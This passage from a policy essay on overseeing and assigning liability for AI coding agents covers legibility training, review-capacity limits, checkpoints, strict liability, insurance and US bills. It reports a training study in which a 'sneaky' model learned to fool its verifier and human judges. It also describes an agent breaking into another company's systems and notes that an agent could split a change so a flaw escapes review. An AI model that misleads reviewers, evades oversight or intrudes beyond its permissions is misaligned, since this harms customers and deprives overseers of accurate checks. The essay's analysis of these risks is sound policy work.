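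The researchers then trained a strong model together with a much weaker one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The strong model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier learned from these attempts and became harder to fool. As training went on, people also judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately, although the training had used only the small verifier.

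The model that learned to write clearer, more checkable solutions was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. A company may still prefer the more legible model. Suppose one agent makes 50 faults in 1,000 changes and reviewers catch 20% of them, while a more legible agent makes 80 faults and reviewers catch 70%. Then 40 of the first agent's faults reach customers, compared with 24 of the second's. The legible agent could make up to 133 faults before as many reached customers as from the first agent, but its reviewers would have more work to send back.

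People also became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions as training went on, so the same method produced a model that was better at misleading them. A developer that rewards solutions for convincing a reviewer therefore has to be sure it isn't rewarding wrong ones. That was easy in the experiment because every problem had a known answer, but someone training a model to advise on drug programmes would have no such answers. The experiment also used grade-school mathematics, which is very different from payment systems. The experiment is good evidence that checkability depends partly on training, but weak evidence that developers can preserve it in work beyond expert ability.

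### Limits on time and volume

A regulator could also set rules for the review itself, such as how many qualified people a company must employ, how long they must spend on each item, and how many items each may review. An inspector can check these from staff lists and logs without estimating what anyone would have noticed. A company would know in advance whether it complied, and a later accident would not change whether it had.

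The total time needed for review cannot exceed the reviewer time available. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose the payment company has 120 hours of review time a week and its agent writes 600 changes. At forty minutes each, engineers can review 180. The company must leave 70% of the changes unreviewed, cut each review to twelve minutes, or have the agent write fewer changes. If a proper review takes two 8-hour days, the engineers can complete only seven a week.

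Time limits have some empirical support. According to research that Naito cites, patent examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Volume can also rise suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

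Hiring can't keep up for long if the work of review grows by 30% a year. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the work would delay it by only 11.4 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the amount of work that enters review. An office would estimate each submission's burden from countable features, such as pages, claims and references, and applicants who exceeded the cap would have to wait. In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed figures, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone.

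Naito developed the proposal for institutions that must accept whatever the public sends them. A payment company has an easier problem because it decides how much its agent writes. It could adopt a cap immediately, though it would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for. Counting features has a weakness in software, since an agent could split a large change into thirty small ones that each look simple and leave the flaw in how they interact.

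Another option is to regulate when checks happen. Li and colleagues suppose that an agent has at least a 0.95 probability of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps were right. If the company wants at least an even chance that the work between two checks contains no error, it can allow at most 13 steps between them, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. They also recommend a check before any irreversible action, such as deleting a database or releasing a batch of payments.

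American officials are starting to adopt process duties for AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a House bill that would let a federal agency require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI-driven development work they complete without human review.

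The main weakness of process duties is that a company can follow the process and still catch nothing. The payment engineer's review would have satisfied a rule requiring forty minutes, but so would a review by someone who left the file open for that long without reading it. The *BMJ* reviewers who missed most of the planted errors were also following an established process. A process duty is therefore most useful for preventing reviews that could not work, such as four-minute approvals of payment code.

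Competent people also have to set the numbers. Whether L should be forty minutes or two days depends on how much more reviewers catch with the extra time, and only someone who can tell whether a step was right can supply the 0.95 in the checkpoint calculation. Regulators would still have to measure catch rates, but they could do so before any accident.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an activity pays for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. The customers who paid twice would have to show only that they lost money and that the payment system caused it. Nobody would have to describe a competent reviewer, choose a threshold, or ask what an engineer should have seen in March.

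Strict liability also removes much of the hindsight problem. Investigators would still know the outcome, but the rule requires them to consider it. They could still be biased when identifying the cause, because an explanation that fits the accident neatly may seem more certain than it is.

American tort law already treats activities it calls ultrahazardous this way. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs among them because it creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Porcaro wrote after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. OpenAI reportedly did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. The victim in such a case can hardly be expected to prove what OpenAI's overseers should have noticed. The argument is less convincing for an agent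 that edits a photo-sharing app.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to deal with flaws that no reviewer would catch. In an earlier example, a new agent made 20 faults in a thousand changes, 18 of them below the threshold for blame. Suppose each fault costs customers $50,000 on average, and a $200,000 simulator would prevent half of the 18. Under a reviewer standard, the company pays nothing for those faults, so the simulator saves it nothing. Under strict liability, the simulator saves the company $450,000 and is worth buying. Unlike a duty to review carefully, strict liability also gives the company a reason to use the agent less where the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

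*The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026) describes strict liability as moving risk from society to the companies that expect large revenues from AI. Justice Utter similarly saw the glaucoma case as a choice about who should bear the loss. A company can spread the cost of an accident over its prices, but a customer who can't pay the rent because of a duplicate charge can't pass that loss on to anyone.

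The main objection to strict liability is that companies might withhold useful systems. A developer collects only part of its model's benefit but would pay for all the harm. If a medical model saves a hundred patients and injures two, the developer may face two large claims and receive little for the hundred. Legislators could limit this effect by capping damages or by restricting strict liability to certain kinds of harm, but a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, which a developer may already be unable to pay for. A company with $1 billion in assets loses no more from $50 billion in damage than from $1 billion.

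Insurance solves part of this problem. An insurer can pay claims that would ruin a single company, and can charge less to customers who test their agents well. But insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, and companies that use the same software can fail together, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million each year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about $10 million in annual claims and will rarely see more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but about once in a hundred years the claims reach $1 billion.

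An insurer would also need to know which companies are riskier. It would probably ask how many planted faults their engineers catch, how long reviews take, and whether a reviewer can stop a release. The insurer would still be judging reviewers' competence, but to set a premium rather than to assign blame. An uncertain catch rate is better suited to this purpose, because an insurer can charge slightly more for a rate of 45% than for one of 55% without deciding that one engineer is to blame and another isn't.

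### The liability bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the current proposals. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasised civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states' freedom to adopt stronger rules. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the December discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

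That summary mentions no need to prove carelessness, so the provision looks like strict liability. It fits the Hugging Face break-in well but applies less clearly to the double payments. The agent wrote a flawed change, an engineer approved it, and the payment company's computers charged the customers. A court would have to decide whether this was the model's action or the company's, and whose intention matters, since the agent did what the engineer had asked and nobody intended the result.

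Other proposals place the responsibility differently. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

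Senate negotiators, by contrast, were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care normally requires a court to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. After an accident, judges would have to decide what tools, time and knowledge to assume such a company had.

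Even strict liability requires competent people to establish what happened. Someone has to trace the duplicate charges to the retry code and rule out a fault at the bank. Legislators have to decide which losses count as harm, such as whether a customer who got the money back within an hour is owed anything for the worry. When a drug programme chosen on a model's advice fails after fifteen years, the patients who went without a treatment can't show that the other programme would have produced one, so no court could order the developer to pay them, even if the advice was wrong.
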